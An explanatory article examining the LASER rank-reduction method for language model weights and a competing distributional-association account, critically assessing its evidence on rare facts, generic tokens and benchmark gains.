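# What the LASER rank-reduction results suggest about noise and memorization in language model weights

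## What is LASER, and what did it find?

LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction, edits a language model after training. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and most of what it has learned is stored in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LASER keeps a small part of one matrix and discards the rest, without changing the other matrices or retraining the model. Engineers have long deleted weights to make networks smaller, and they can often remove over 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. Surprisingly, LASER improves accuracy on some tasks, occasionally by 20 percentage points or more.

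Pratyusha Sharma, Jordan Ash and Dipendra Misra first reported the effect in *The Truth is in There*, a December 2023 preprint that they published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Sharma was a doctoral student at MIT and did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research in New York, where Ash and Misra were researchers. Sharma and colleagues think the deleted part of the matrix held conflicting answers, a kind of noise that hid facts the model had rarely seen in training. The size and generality of the gains don't depend on whether this explanation is right.

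### The matrices inside a transformer

All the models in the paper are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. GPT-J, the paper's main model, has 28 blocks and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each block, an attention step first mixes information between token positions, using four matrices. An MLP layer then processes each position separately. Its input matrix, U_in, expands the vector to 16,384 numbers, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number, and its output matrix, U_out, reduces the result to 4,096 numbers. After the last block, one more matrix turns each vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

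Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it. If u is the vector that enters the MLP layer, the vector that leaves the block is

h = u + MLP(u)

The "u +" part is the residual connection. It carries forward the output of all the earlier blocks regardless of what happens to the second term, which is why you can remove most of an MLP layer without breaking the model.

### Rank reduction

Any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces:

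W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

A single piece can do only one thing. It measures how far the incoming vector points along the direction vᵢ, and it outputs that much of the direction uᵢ, scaled by a number σᵢ, the singular value. The directions vᵢ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the uᵢ. This way of writing a matrix is its singular value decomposition (SVD), and by convention the largest singular value comes first. The rank of W is the number of pieces whose singular value is not zero. To reduce the rank to r, one keeps the first r pieces and drops the others:

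Wᵣ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

LASER removes the pieces with small singular values, which Sharma and colleagues call "higher-order components," and keeps those with large singular values, which they call "lower-order components."

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. It is the sum of a large piece, for the singular value 4, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and a small piece, for the singular value 2, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Without the small piece, the input (1, 1) still gives (4, 4), but (1, −1) gives zero instead of (2, −2), and (1, 0) gives (2, 2) instead of (3, 1). If the outputs were scores for two candidate answers, the input (1, 0) would have favored the first answer before the deletion and would produce a tie after it.

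The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees that no other matrix of rank r or less is closer to W than this truncated sum. The distance between two matrices here is the length of the largest output that their difference can produce from an input of length one. In the example, this distance is 2, the singular value of the dropped piece. But theiguarantee concerns only the matrix, so only testing can show how often the model's real inputs point along the dropped directions and whether the output there was useful.

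### How the search works

A LASER edit has three settings: the type of matrix, the block it is in, and the fraction ρ of the maximum rank to keep. For most of their experiments, Sharma and colleagues considered U_in and U_out in every block, with ρ at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. For GPT-J, that makes 2 × 28 × 7 = 392 candidate edits. They scored the candidates on 20% of each dataset, picked the one with the highest accuracy, and reported its performance on the other 80%. On *Abstracts*, a Microsoft podcast, Ash described the search as exhaustive and rather expensive (Huizinga, Ash and Misra, 2024).

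Testing on the held-out 80% matters because the best of 392 edits will look good partly by luck on the data used to select it. LASER still needs data, though. In the preprint's abstract, Sharma and colleagues wrote that it requires "no additional parameters or data", and they changed this to "minimal" for the conference version. On the largest dataset, the 20% used for selection is about 13,000 prompts with known answers. They did not test other uses of those answers, such as picking a better prompt, so they compared a tuned edit with an untuned model.

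*GPT-J 6B* (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021), the model's documentation, lists the two widths given above, so U_in is a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix and its rank can be at most 4,096. With ρ = 0.01, the new rank is 1% of that maximum, rounded down to 40, and LASER discards the other 4,056 pieces. The full matrix holds 67 million numbers, about 1.1% of the whole model, while the 40 remaining pieces need only about 820,000.

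Sharma and colleagues make a slip in the caption to their table of best settings. They give the reduced rank as 4 and describe the cut as about 99%, but rank 4 would be a cut of 99.9%. They ran a finer search for GPT-J on the main dataset and may have had a deeper cut in mind, but the ρ they list corresponds to rank 40.

### The main experiment

Sharma and colleagues began with GPT-J and CounterFact, a set of factual prompts built from triples of subject, relation and answer, such as "Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French". Misra said on the podcast that they chose these because GPT-J's training data, the Pile, is public and CounterFact has several paraphrases of each question. Every answer is a single token for GPT-J, and the model scores a point only if that token is its top prediction. If it continues "Her mother tongue is" with "the", it scores zero, just as it would for "German".

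Unedited, GPT-J got 13.1% of the held-out prompts right. With U_in in the last block cut to 1% of its rank, it got 24.0%. That is close to 6,000 more correct prompts out of about 52,600, which rules out chance, though the edited model is still wrong three times out of four. The authors also tried cutting several MLP matrices at once, adding edits greedily from the last block backwards, and reached 29.2%. (They label this figure top-10 accuracy in one sentence, but they compare it directly with the 24.0%, so it is presumably the same measure.)

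As LASER cut the rank further, the edited model kept the answers it already had right and added new ones. A random disturbance would also have made some correct answers wrong. But performance dipped when the cut reached 99.95%, or about rank 2.

LASER also made GPT-J more consistent across paraphrases, a second sign that its effect was systematic. Among the questions that GPT-J already answered correctly, Sharma and colleagues measured the share for which it also got every paraphrase right, and LASER raised that share by roughly 24.8 percentage points. This is arguably more interesting than the headline improvement, because a model that answers correctly under only one wording can't retrieve the fact reliably.

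LASER's cuts also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On the Pile, it rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to the input matrices, and to 4.9 after cuts to the output matrices. The LASER paper suggests that adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how sharply it concentrates its probabilities, might repair this, but says that what the worsening corresponds to is not fully understood. The increase is small, but it means the deleted pieces were doing something useful on ordinary text, which makes it hard to call them noise without qualification.

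### Other tasks and models

The full comparison covers three models, RoBERTa, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on eight tasks. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations, though the gains varied greatly in size. It stayed flat in one combination and fell slightly in the other.

| Task | Model | Matrix, block (from 0), rank kept | Accuracy, % | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | GPT-J | U_in, 27, 1% | 13.1 → 24.0 | 5.78 → 5.05 |
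| CounterFact | Llama 2 | U_in, 28, 5% | 35.6 → 37.6 | 3.61 → 3.49 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | GPT-J | U_in, 27, 1% | 51.8 → 65.9 | 3.52 → 2.86 |
| HotPotQA (harder questions, longer answers) | GPT-J | U_in, 27, 10% | 19.6 → 19.5 | 3.40 → 3.39 |
| Bios Gender (gender from a biography) | GPT-J | U_in, 14, 1% | 70.9 → 97.5 | 3.86 → 4.20 |
| FEVER (is a claim true or false) | GPT-J | U_in, 24, 1% | 50.2 → 56.2 | 1.24 → 1.27 |
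| TruthfulQA (is an answer true or false) | RoBERTa | U_in, 0, 1% | 56.2 → 56.2 | 1.60 → 1.42 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-J | U_in, 7, 80% | 54.9 → 55.6 | 1.02 → 1.01 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 | U_in, 30, 5% | 50.5 → 56.2 | 0.95 → 1.04 |
| Epistemic Reasoning (does one sentence follow from another) | Llama 2 | U_out, 28, 1% | 44.8 → 63.4 | 0.78 → 0.73 |

Accuracy on Bios Gender, where LASER's result is most striking, depends only on which of two words, "male" or "female", the model finds more probable. Log loss measures the probability of the correct word against the entire vocabulary, and lower is better. A loss of 4.20 corresponds to a probability of about 1.5% on a typical prompt, down from about 2.1% before the edit. GPT-J therefore gave most of the probability to words other than these two, and LASER made the correct word less probable while greatly improving the ordering of the pair. The better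 ordering is still a real gain. Deletion cannot add knowledge about a biography to a model, so GPT-J must already have been computing what it needed, and something in U_in of block 14 was interfering.

Loss got worse in six of the 24 combinations, all on tasks where the model chooses from a short list of labels. Loss improved for every model on the three tasks with open-ended answers.

Another problem is that the models could barely do several of the two-label tasks before LASER. On FEVER, RoBERTa started at 50.0% and GPT-J at 50.2%, about what random guessing would score on an evenly split set. On Epistemic Reasoning, these two quite different models both started at exactly 37.1%, as would happen if both gave the same label to every question. A model that always gave the other label would then score 62.9%, close to Llama 2's 63.4% after LASER. TruthfulQA shows a similar pattern, with RoBERTa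 (before and after LASER) and Llama 2 (after LASER) all scoring 56.2%. Llama 2's 18.6-point gain on Epistemic Reasoning could therefore be little more than a change of default answer, though this is a guess because Sharma and colleagues do not break the results down by label.

LASER's small gains on TruthfulQA are weak evidence for the denoising idea, and a null result would also be weak evidence against it, because the models tested do so poorly on the task. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, where training text makes the false answer likely. If LASER uncovers true but rarely stated facts, the effect might show up here. On a multiple-choice version, however, no model Lin and colleagues tried, including GPT-J, did significantly better than random guessing. Sharma and colleagues instead asked for a true-or-false verdict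 on each answer separately, and their baselines were also close to chance.

### Which matrices, and how deep the cuts go

On CounterFact, reducing the rank of the MLP matrices in GPT-J's early blocks raises the loss, while doing so in the late blocks lowers it. The effect changes direction around block 20. Misra's January 2024 talk, *Improving Reasoning in Language Models with LASER*, showed that larger reductions strengthen both effects. The attention matrices can also lose most of their rank without much harm, but reducing it brings little benefit.

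The residual connection may be part of the reason. An error in block 2 changes the input to every later block, so each of them works from a vector unlike those it was trained on. An error in block 27 can affect only the final prediction. This explains why early cuts do harm and why late cuts are tolerable, but not why late cuts help, which Sharma and colleagues list as an open question.

The late-layer pattern also holds in only two of the three models. In Llama 2, all eight best edits fall between blocks 24 and 30 out of 32. GPT-J's are mostly late, but they range from the last block for CounterFact to the middle for Bios Gender and block 7 for TruthfulQA. In RoBERTa, five of the eight best edits are in the first four of its 12 blocks, and most of them are mild.

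LASER removes a substantial part of what GPT-J's late MLP matrices do, because those matrices are not nearly low-rank to begin with. Sharma and colleagues checked this with effective rank, which counts the pieces of a matrix by how evenly the singular values are spread over them. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each singular value divided by the total. The two-by-two matrix above has singular values 4 and 2, which gives an effective rank of about 1.9; values of 4 and 0.01 would give barely more than 1. GPT-J's late MLP matrices have a lower effective rank than its early ones, but it is still far above the rank at which LASER works best.

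Two side experiments in the paper suggest that the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the SVD. Setting the smallest individual weights of a late MLP matrix to zero produced a similar improvement for GPT-J on CounterFact. Removing the layer completely sometimes worked better than leaving it at full rank, although keeping a low-rank version worked better still. So at least some of the gain comes from removing a late layer's contribution, regardless of what the retained components contain.

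### Beyond language, and the limits of the tests

Sharma and colleagues also tried LASER on a small transformer trained on a million optimally played games of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. (The model has six layers according to the results table and five according to the appendix.) LASER raised the share of puzzles solved from 50.67% to 53%, and the average return from 0.575 to 0.965 out of a maximum of 10. Sharma and colleagues call these improvements much smaller than those on language models, and suggest that the effect may be specific to text or may need a larger model. A gain of just over two percentage points, after a search for the best edit, is weak evidence that the effect extends beyond language.

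The title's claim of better "reasoning" oversells the results, since most of the tests require a stored fact or a label. Epistemic Reasoning is the clearest test of inference from given premises, but its results may be explained by the model giving a default answer. Scores on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, hardly changed. Ash made a more modest claim on the podcast, saying that the gains appear on questions with concrete answers, as opposed to open-ended generation.

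The models are also old, with RoBERTa dating from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and Llama 2 from 2023. Only GPT-J had the large gain on CounterFact, and the other two improved by 2 points each. On their project page, *LASER*, Sharma, Ash and Misra later reported an improvement of 5 to 6 points for Phi-1.5, another 2023 model, but warned that there is no mathematical guarantee the method will help on any given model or task.

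## Why did the authors conclude that noise hides rarely seen facts?

GPT-J gave thousands more correct answers after Sharma and colleagues removed most of one of its matrices. They inferred that the model had already stored those answers and that something in the removed part had kept it from giving them. To support this, they examined which facts the model recovered and what the removed part produced by itself. Both analyses use only GPT-J and CounterFact, so they give no direct evidence about RoBERTa or Llama 2.

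### Which facts came back

Sharma and colleagues searched the Pile's training text for passages that mention both the subject and the answer of each CounterFact item, which for Danielle Darrieux would be her name and "French". They grouped the items by whether they had fewer than 50 such passages, 50 to 1,000, or more than 1,000, and found that LASER helped most in the group with fewer than 50. On the *Abstracts* podcast, Misra said that research on language models often omits this kind of training-data analysis.

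The result fits the idea that noise hides rare facts. If a fact appeared thousands of times in GPT-J's training data, the right answer should score well above other answers, and a modest disturbance won't change the outcome. The right answer may score only slightly higher for a fact that appeared twenty times. Noise should therefore hide rare facts first, and removing it should bring them back first. But any disturbance would have this effect, whatever it consisted of, so the frequency analysis can't show that the deleted part of the weights held conflicting answers.

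The bar chart for the three groups is also hard to interpret because its vertical axis is labeled "Answers corrected / Originally correct". If the slash means division, each bar shows the number of newly correct answers divided by the number GPT-J originally got right. This ratio favors rare facts if the model starts out worse on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rises from 5% to 10% on rare facts and from 30% to 45% on common ones. The ratio is 1 for the rare facts and 0.5 for the common ones, although the common facts gained three times as many percentage points. Sharma and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and they give no table of group sizes or of each group's accuracy before and after the edit.

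The passage count is only a proxy for what GPT-J learned. For the fact that Paul Citroen's native language is Dutch, the count would include a passage about him and Dutch painting that never mentioned his language, but leave out one that said he grew up speaking the language of the Netherlands.

Some of the recovered answers could also be good guesses, which the paper doesn't rule out. GPT-J may never have learned Darrieux's mother tongue, but her name looks French, and a model that stops answering "the" and starts naming languages will often be right about people with names like hers. The guess would count as a recalled fact on CounterFact. Guessing should matter most for rare facts, where the model has little else to go on, so it could produce the same frequency pattern. One check would be to score separately the items with no matching passage in the Pile, since a correct answer to one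 of those is hard to attribute to memory. The paper doesn't report this breakdown.

LASER's largest gain was on Bios Gender, where the biography is in the prompt, so the gain has no obvious connection to rare facts. The rarity of a fact in the training data could not explain it, though interference from the deleted components still could.

"Memorization" in this argument means storing a single fact. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether GPT-J could reproduce training text word for word, before or after the edit. Their perplexity measurement doesn't test this either. In the main text they describe it as a test on the model's training data, but in the appendix they specify the Pile's validation split, which is held out from training.

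### What the deleted part produces by itself

Next, Sharma and colleagues reversed the edit, keeping the higher-order components that LASER deletes and dropping the lower-order ones. They then looked at the prompts that GPT-J got wrong before LASER and right after it. On these prompts, the unedited model often answered with a generic token such as "the", "a" or "of". With only the higher-order components, the model gave either a generic token or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language.

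Their main illustration is the prompt "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of". With the lower-order part of the matrix, GPT-J answers "Dutch", which is correct. With the higher-order part it answers "French", and with the whole matrix it answers "the". The paper lists twelve other examples, including these:

| Prompt | Lower-order part only | Higher-order part only |
|---|---|---|
| The original language of Hussar Ballad is | Russian | Portuguese |
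| Emmanuelle Devos's profession is a | Actor | Teacher |
| Mike Holmgren plays in the position of | Quarterback | Goalkeeper |
| The native language of Isaac Massa is | Dutch | The |
| The headquarter of Morr Music is located in | Berlin | the |
| Yizhar Harari speaks | Hebrew | To |

Of the twelve examples, six show a wrong answer of the right type and six show a generic token. That even split may only reflect the authors' choice of examples. The paper doesn't give the proportion across all the corrected prompts, and the case for conflicting answers depends on it.

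Sharma and colleagues also measured how close in meaning GPT-J's answers were to the true ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. On average, the higher-order components alone gave answers closer in meaning to the true ones than the whole matrix did, and the similarity fell as they added the lower-order components back. But a wrong answer can score well by being the right type of word, since "French" is much closer in meaning to "Dutch" than "the" is. The result therefore isn't necessarily evidence against deleting the higher-order components.

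The choice of prompts also biases the test. GPT-J answered every one of them wrong with the higher-order components and right without them, so one would expect those components to do badly by themselves. Prompts that GPT-J answered correctly with all its components in place would be more informative. If the higher-order components gave wrong languages and wrong cities there too, they would be a general source of bad answers that the rest of the model usually outweighs. The paper doesn't report this comparison. The authors' conclusion does have some support, because the set of correct answers only grew as they removed more components, which suggests that hardly any correct answer on CounterFact depends on the higher-order ones.

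### How two answers could produce "the"

The higher-order part gives "French", the lower-order part gives "Dutch", and yet together they give neither. Sharma and colleagues hypothesize that the matrix encodes several conflicting responses, which clash and produce a generic token, a sort of "average answer". The scores below are invented, but they show how this could happen:

| Candidate | Score from lower-order part | Score from higher-order part | Total |
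|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| French | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| the | 3 | 3 | 6 |

"The" scores a close second in both parts, so it has the highest total. Without the higher-order part, "Dutch" scores highest, with 4 against 3 for "the".

By the same arithmetic, conflict between answers isn't enough to make a generic token win. If each part had given "the" a score of 1, its total would be 2, and "Dutch" and "French" would tie at 4. A generic token can win only if its own score is high enough, and Sharma and colleagues don't say where that score comes from. In the six listed examples where the higher-order part alone produces a generic token, there may be no conflict between answers. The deleted components may have favored words like "the", perhaps as part of the grammar the model had learned.

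LASER also raises GPT-J's top-10 accuracy on CounterFact, which suggests that it does more than remove "the" from first place. Top-10 accuracy counts an answer as correct if it is among the ten most probable tokens. If the edit had only demoted "the" and moved everything else up one place, only answers ranked eleventh could have entered the top ten. The edit probably reorders the candidates more widely, though it could do so by demoting a group of generic tokens.

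### What the rest of the network contributes

The table of invented scores assumes that the outputs of the two parts simply add up. For GPT-J's best edit on CounterFact, they don't. That edit was to U_in, and the MLP layer applies a nonlinear function, g, after U_in. Leaving out constant terms,

MLP(u) = U_out g(U_in u)

U_in is the sum of a lower-order part, L, and a higher-order part, H. The complete layer computes g(Lu + Hu), which is generally different from g(Lu) + g(Hu). ReLU, a common choice for g, replaces negative numbers with zero. If L contributes 3 to one of the layer's internal numbers and H contributes −2, the complete layer passes on 1, while L alone would pass on 3 and H alone would pass on 0. H would therefore appear to do nothing here when tested by itself, even though it reduces the value by two thirds in the complete model.

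Sharma and colleagues don't discuss this complication. They write that they ran the higher-order test on "the final weight matrix", which is presumably U_in in the last block. U_out would be a cleaner test, because its output is added to the residual sum without passing through a nonlinear function, so the contributions of its two parts do add.

The residual connection causes a different problem, because it carries the vector u from the earlier blocks to the output. When GPT-J answers "French" with only the higher-order components, the answer depends on both those components and the earlier blocks. The earlier blocks may already have narrowed the answer to a language, and the higher-order components may then have changed it from Dutch to French. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes the test as showing what the components encode on their own.

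One could separate the two contributions by removing the last MLP layer and checking GPT-J's answers on the same prompts. Only u would remain, so any correct answer would have to come from what the earlier blocks supplied. Sharma and colleagues did try removing a layer, which sometimes helped, but they report only the overall effect. The earlier blocks could plausibly supply a correct answer. The paper cites work on "early exiting", in which researchers send the vector from an intermediate block straight to the final prediction step and can still get the correct output.

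Part of LASER's gain may therefore come from weakening a late layer that was overriding an answer the model had already found. This can't explain the whole gain, since keeping a low-rank version of the layer worked better than removing it. Sharma and colleagues don't say how much of the gain it explains, so it is hard to tell whether the errors come from the higher-order components specifically or from the late layer as a whole.

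Their experiment with individual weights suggests that the noise is in the layer as a whole. Zeroing the smallest weights, a method called absolute weight pruning, helped GPT-J about as much as LASER did, yet pruning can strengthen a direction that LASER removes. In the earlier example with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), LASER changed the output for the input (1, −1) from (2, −2) to zero. Pruning the two 1s leaves rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), which turn the same input into (3, −3).

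If such different edits help to a similar degree, the cause may be something they share, such as disrupting a late layer. There would then be less reason to think that wrong answers are stored in the small singular directions. This is only suggestive, since a large matrix may not behave like the two-by-two example. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the two edits corrected the same prompts. Sharma and colleagues do not report whether the corrected prompts overlap, and they leave the connection between the methods to future work.

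### How sure the authors are

Sharma and colleagues state the denoising idea with varying confidence. In their analysis, they "hypothesize" that conflicting responses clash, and say the higher-order components "anecdotally appear to often capture incorrect responses of the correct type". In a figure caption, they write that this happens "sometimes", while Misra said "typically" in the January 2024 talk. They wrote in the preprint that higher-order components "can introduce noise in decision making", but dropped the word "can" from the conference version. In the paper's conclusion, they treat denoising as what LASER does in these cases, but their ICLR slides present it under the heading "Hypothesis: Denoising". Without a count of how often each kind of answer appeared, the evidence best supports "sometimes".

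The LASER paper makes no specific claim about where a model stores facts. It cites some researchers who place facts in the MLP layers of particular blocks, and others who find that they can change the same fact by editing any of several layers, which suggests that its storage is spread out. The conclusion that noise hides rarely seen facts does not depend on which view is right, since deleting part of block 27 could uncover a fact stored anywhere earlier in the network.

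Sharma's later summaries focus on the effect. *Discovering and Engineering the Computation Underlying Large Intelligent Agents* (Sharma, 2025), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes experimental methods for characterizing what language models have learned and using that knowledge to improve them without further training. Its abstract doesn't mention noise, nor does the abstract for Sharma's talk of the same title at the University of Washington in March 2025. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), which Sharma co-wrote, introduces LASER as a demonstration that pruning higher-order components can raise accuracy. These descriptions are too brief to suggest that Sharma has backed away from the denoising hypothesis.

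The paper ends with three open questions: why higher-order components accumulate noisy answers during training, how the model's architecture affects this, and why it happens in the later MLP layers. The question about training matters most for the denoising account because, until it is answered, "noise" means little more than whatever lowers accuracy on CounterFact.

On the podcast, Ash offered what he called a rough idea of why LASER works at all. Training text varies in quality, and a model might turn out better if its developers removed the bad text first. Pruning the model with LASER may be roughly equivalent to pruning its training data, in which case the noisy components would come from noisy text. The LASER paper doesn't test this, but one could train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and see whether LASER helps the filtered one less.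 Ash also wondered whether some of the benefit of LoRA, which adapts a model to a task by adding a small number of trainable parameters, comes from removing information too.

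## Are the removed components noise or something the model learned?

Sharma and colleagues did not explain why noise would build up in the higher-order components during training. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) offers an explanation in which at least some of what LASER deletes is probably not noise. A model that continues "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "the" is following a pattern common in ordinary English. On their account, MLP layers learn such patterns very early in training, while attention learns to use the rest of the prompt. Reducing the rank of an MLP layer's weights would then weaken the pattern, so that the model gives the answer it draws from the prompt instead.

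Chen and colleagues use "distributional association" for a prediction that depends only on the last token, and their standard example is "the" after "in". They count any prediction that combines several tokens as in-context reasoning. By that definition, recalling that Madrid is in Spain is reasoning, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". They acknowledge that one could just as well call it retrieving a stored association.

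### A toy task where the noise is known

To study how the two kinds of prediction compete, Chen and colleagues built a task from 65 characters and one extra noise token, which is the same in every sequence. For each sequence, they pick a right answer at random. Whenever a certain trigger character appears, the next token is the right answer with probability 1 − α and the noise token with probability α, which they set to 0.5. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token. Because the right answer varies between sequences, the model can find it only by looking back at what followed the trigger earlier.

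A two-layer transformer trained on this task predicted the noise token about half the time. When Chen and colleagues deleted its second MLP layer, the probability of the right answer rose to about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend only to places where the right answer followed the trigger, and the second MLP layer had been adding the noise token. Deleting the first MLP layer instead made the model predict the noise token with high probability.

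The unedited model had learned its training data correctly, though. Half of the training sequences ended in the noise token, so no model could do better on them than to predict it half the time. The edit looks like an improvement because the test sequences contained no noise token. Similarly, answering "the" counts as wrong on CounterFact, even where it would begin a true sentence.

### Why the MLP layer learns the pattern first

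After about five training steps, the toy model predicted the noise token almost every time, and it learned to find the right answer only later. The paper's first theorem explains this order for a simpler model that has one attention layer, one linear feed-forward layer in place of the MLP, and trainable weights that all start at zero.

Such a model begins by giving each of the N + 1 tokens the same probability, 1/(N + 1). A training step raises a token's score in proportion to how often that token was the correct continuation, minus the probability the model gave it. The feed-forward layer receives only the last position, which is always the trigger, so every training sequence pushes it in a consistent way. The push is

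α − 1/(N + 1) for the noise token, and

(1 − α)/N − 1/(N + 1) for each ordinary token.

With α = 0.5 and N = 65, these equal 0.485 and −0.007. The right answers cancel out because they differ between sequences, while the noise token stays the same.

Attention starts out weighing all positions equally, so it receives an average of the whole sequence, and any given token makes up only about 1/N of that average. If η_f and η_v are the learning rates of the two layers, the noise token's lead over the other tokens after one step is roughly

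η_f · α from the feed-forward layer, and

η_v · α/N from attention.

In this example, the first is 65 times the second when the learning rates are equal. The feed-forward layer also needs far fewer training sequences before the lead is reliable. The number it needs grows with the logarithm of N, while attention needs on the order of N.

A second theorem shows that, in its next step, attention starts to favor the right answer over the noise token. The comparison with English is weaker here. Chen and colleagues note in an appendix that their argument depends on the noise token being rarer in the sequence than ordinary tokens, and that the result would reverse if it were more common. Generic tokens are common in English, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of English Wikipedia.

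### When a small singular direction holds the noise

Deleting a whole MLP layer is a cruder edit than LASER. The third theorem in Chen and colleagues' paper covers a case where removing only part of a matrix is the right edit. The model in this case has no MLP layers, and its value matrix (the part of attention that determines what information it passes on) has to store both the right answers and the noise.

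They reduce this to two inputs, each with its own right answer, and a noise token that follows either input with probability α. The trained matrix is then a sum of two pieces. One separates the two answers, and the other moves the noise token up or down against both of them. Following their proof with α = 0.3, the scores for one input late in training would be roughly these:

| Candidate | Score from larger piece | Score from smaller piece | Total |
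|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | −0.72 | 2.28 |
| Other input's answer | −3 | −0.72 | −3.72 |
| Noise token | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The totals give the right answer a probability of 70% and the noise token 30%, matching the training data. Removing the smaller piece changes these probabilities to 95% and 5%. With more training, the larger piece keeps growing, and the noise token's probability after the removal shrinks towards zero.

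The smaller piece raises the noise token by the same amount for either input, so it does not contain a rival answer. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, propose that the removed components contain conflicting answers.

The theorem covers a narrow case, with two inputs, perpendicular token vectors, weights that start at exactly zero, and α between 0.2 and 0.4. In experiments, Chen and colleagues got the same result for any α below 0.4. They also say that with many inputs the noise may not occupy the smallest singular direction, in which case dropping the smallest components would miss it. The theorem is also about an attention matrix, whereas LASER's gains come almost entirely from MLP matrices. In the toy transformer with MLP layers, the best edit was to delete the entire second MLP layer. So the theory explains why a late MLP layer might favor a generic token, and separately why a small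 component might, but it doesn't derive LASER's result that cutting the small components of an MLP matrix works better than removing the layer.

### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues also ran LASER on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", they cut the input matrix of the last MLP layer of the 1-billion-parameter model to 1.25% of its rank. The five most probable tokens changed as follows:

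| Next token | Before LASER | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

If the edit had only lowered the probabilities of "the" and "a" and shared out the difference among the other words in proportion, "Spain" would have reached about 0.18. It reached 0.30, and its lead over "southern" doubled. This suggests that the deleted components affected more than a couple of very frequent words. It doesn't contradict the account, since "in southern" is also a common phrase.

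The unedited model continues the prompt with "the north of Spain". This is wrong, since Madrid is in the center, but it shows that the model had connected Madrid with Spain and would name the country within a few words. Chen and colleagues remark that a better prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", gets "Spain" without any edit, but they set this aside because longer prompts take more compute to run. The better prompt is a serious objection to reading the result as the recovery of a hidden fact. If a few extra words bring out the answer, the model could already retrieve it, and LASER changed which acceptable continuation came first. One example about a famous capital can't show whether the same is true of the obscure facts in CounterFact.

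Larger tests gave similar results to the Madrid example. On 20 more factual prompts, LASER lowered the probability of "the" relative to the correct answer in three sizes of Pythia. On 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", it raised the probability ratio of the correct name to "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 in a copy of the model saved at step 14,000. Chen and colleagues searched for the best settings on each dataset and mention no held-out prompts, so the reported effects are probably larger than they would be on new prompts.

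The saved copies of Pythia also confirm the order of learning. The model ranked "the" among its top predictions after a preposition from about step 10, but it began to prefer the correct name in the Mary and John sentences only after about step 2,000.

### Arithmetic with and without worked examples

Next they tried GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Researchers usually put a few solved problems, called shots, in the prompt to show the model how to reason step by step. The table shows percent accuracy before and after LASER, which here cut the output matrix of a late MLP layer to 2% of its rank.

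| Model | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

All three models improved with one or two solved problems in the prompt and got worse with four or eight. Apart from Phi-3's ten-point gain with one solved problem, the changes are small and some could be due to chance, so the consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single result.

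Each model's best score came without LASER. If the deleted components were only noise, removing them should help with any prompt, or at least do no harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the edit removes "spurious distributional associations". Solved problems in the prompt may also reduce the influence of these associations, by showing the model what kind of text should come next. Adding a second solved problem raised unedited Phi-3's score by 16 points, more than LASER did. With eight, the associations would have little influence left, and the edit would mostly remove something useful. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the Madrid example, where a few extra words also made the edit unnecessary.

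### Habits or conflicting answers?

In both accounts, a late MLP layer overrides an answer that the model could otherwise give, and reducing the rank of that layer's weights lets the model give that answer. Both can also explain why the reduction helps most with rare facts.

Sharma and colleagues think "the" is what remains after several specific answers clash, while Chen and colleagues think the model learned it directly, because "the" very often follows "in" or "of". The second explanation is simpler, and unlike the first, it explains why "the" has a high score to begin with. It would also explain why LASER slightly increases perplexity, since predicting "the" after these words is often right in ordinary text, even though it is wrong on CounterFact.

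An association with the last token does not explain wrong answers of the right type as easily, such as "French" for Paul Citroen, because the last token gives no reason for a model to name a language. Chen and colleagues mention that their definition of a distributional association could be extended to everything the vector at the last position contains, which may include earlier words. "French" could then be a habitual continuation of "native speaker of", learned from sentences about other people. If so, the conflicting answers would also be distributional associations, but with longer phrases. Neither paper tests this, though one could check whether the wrong answers are the most common ones in the training text for each phrase.

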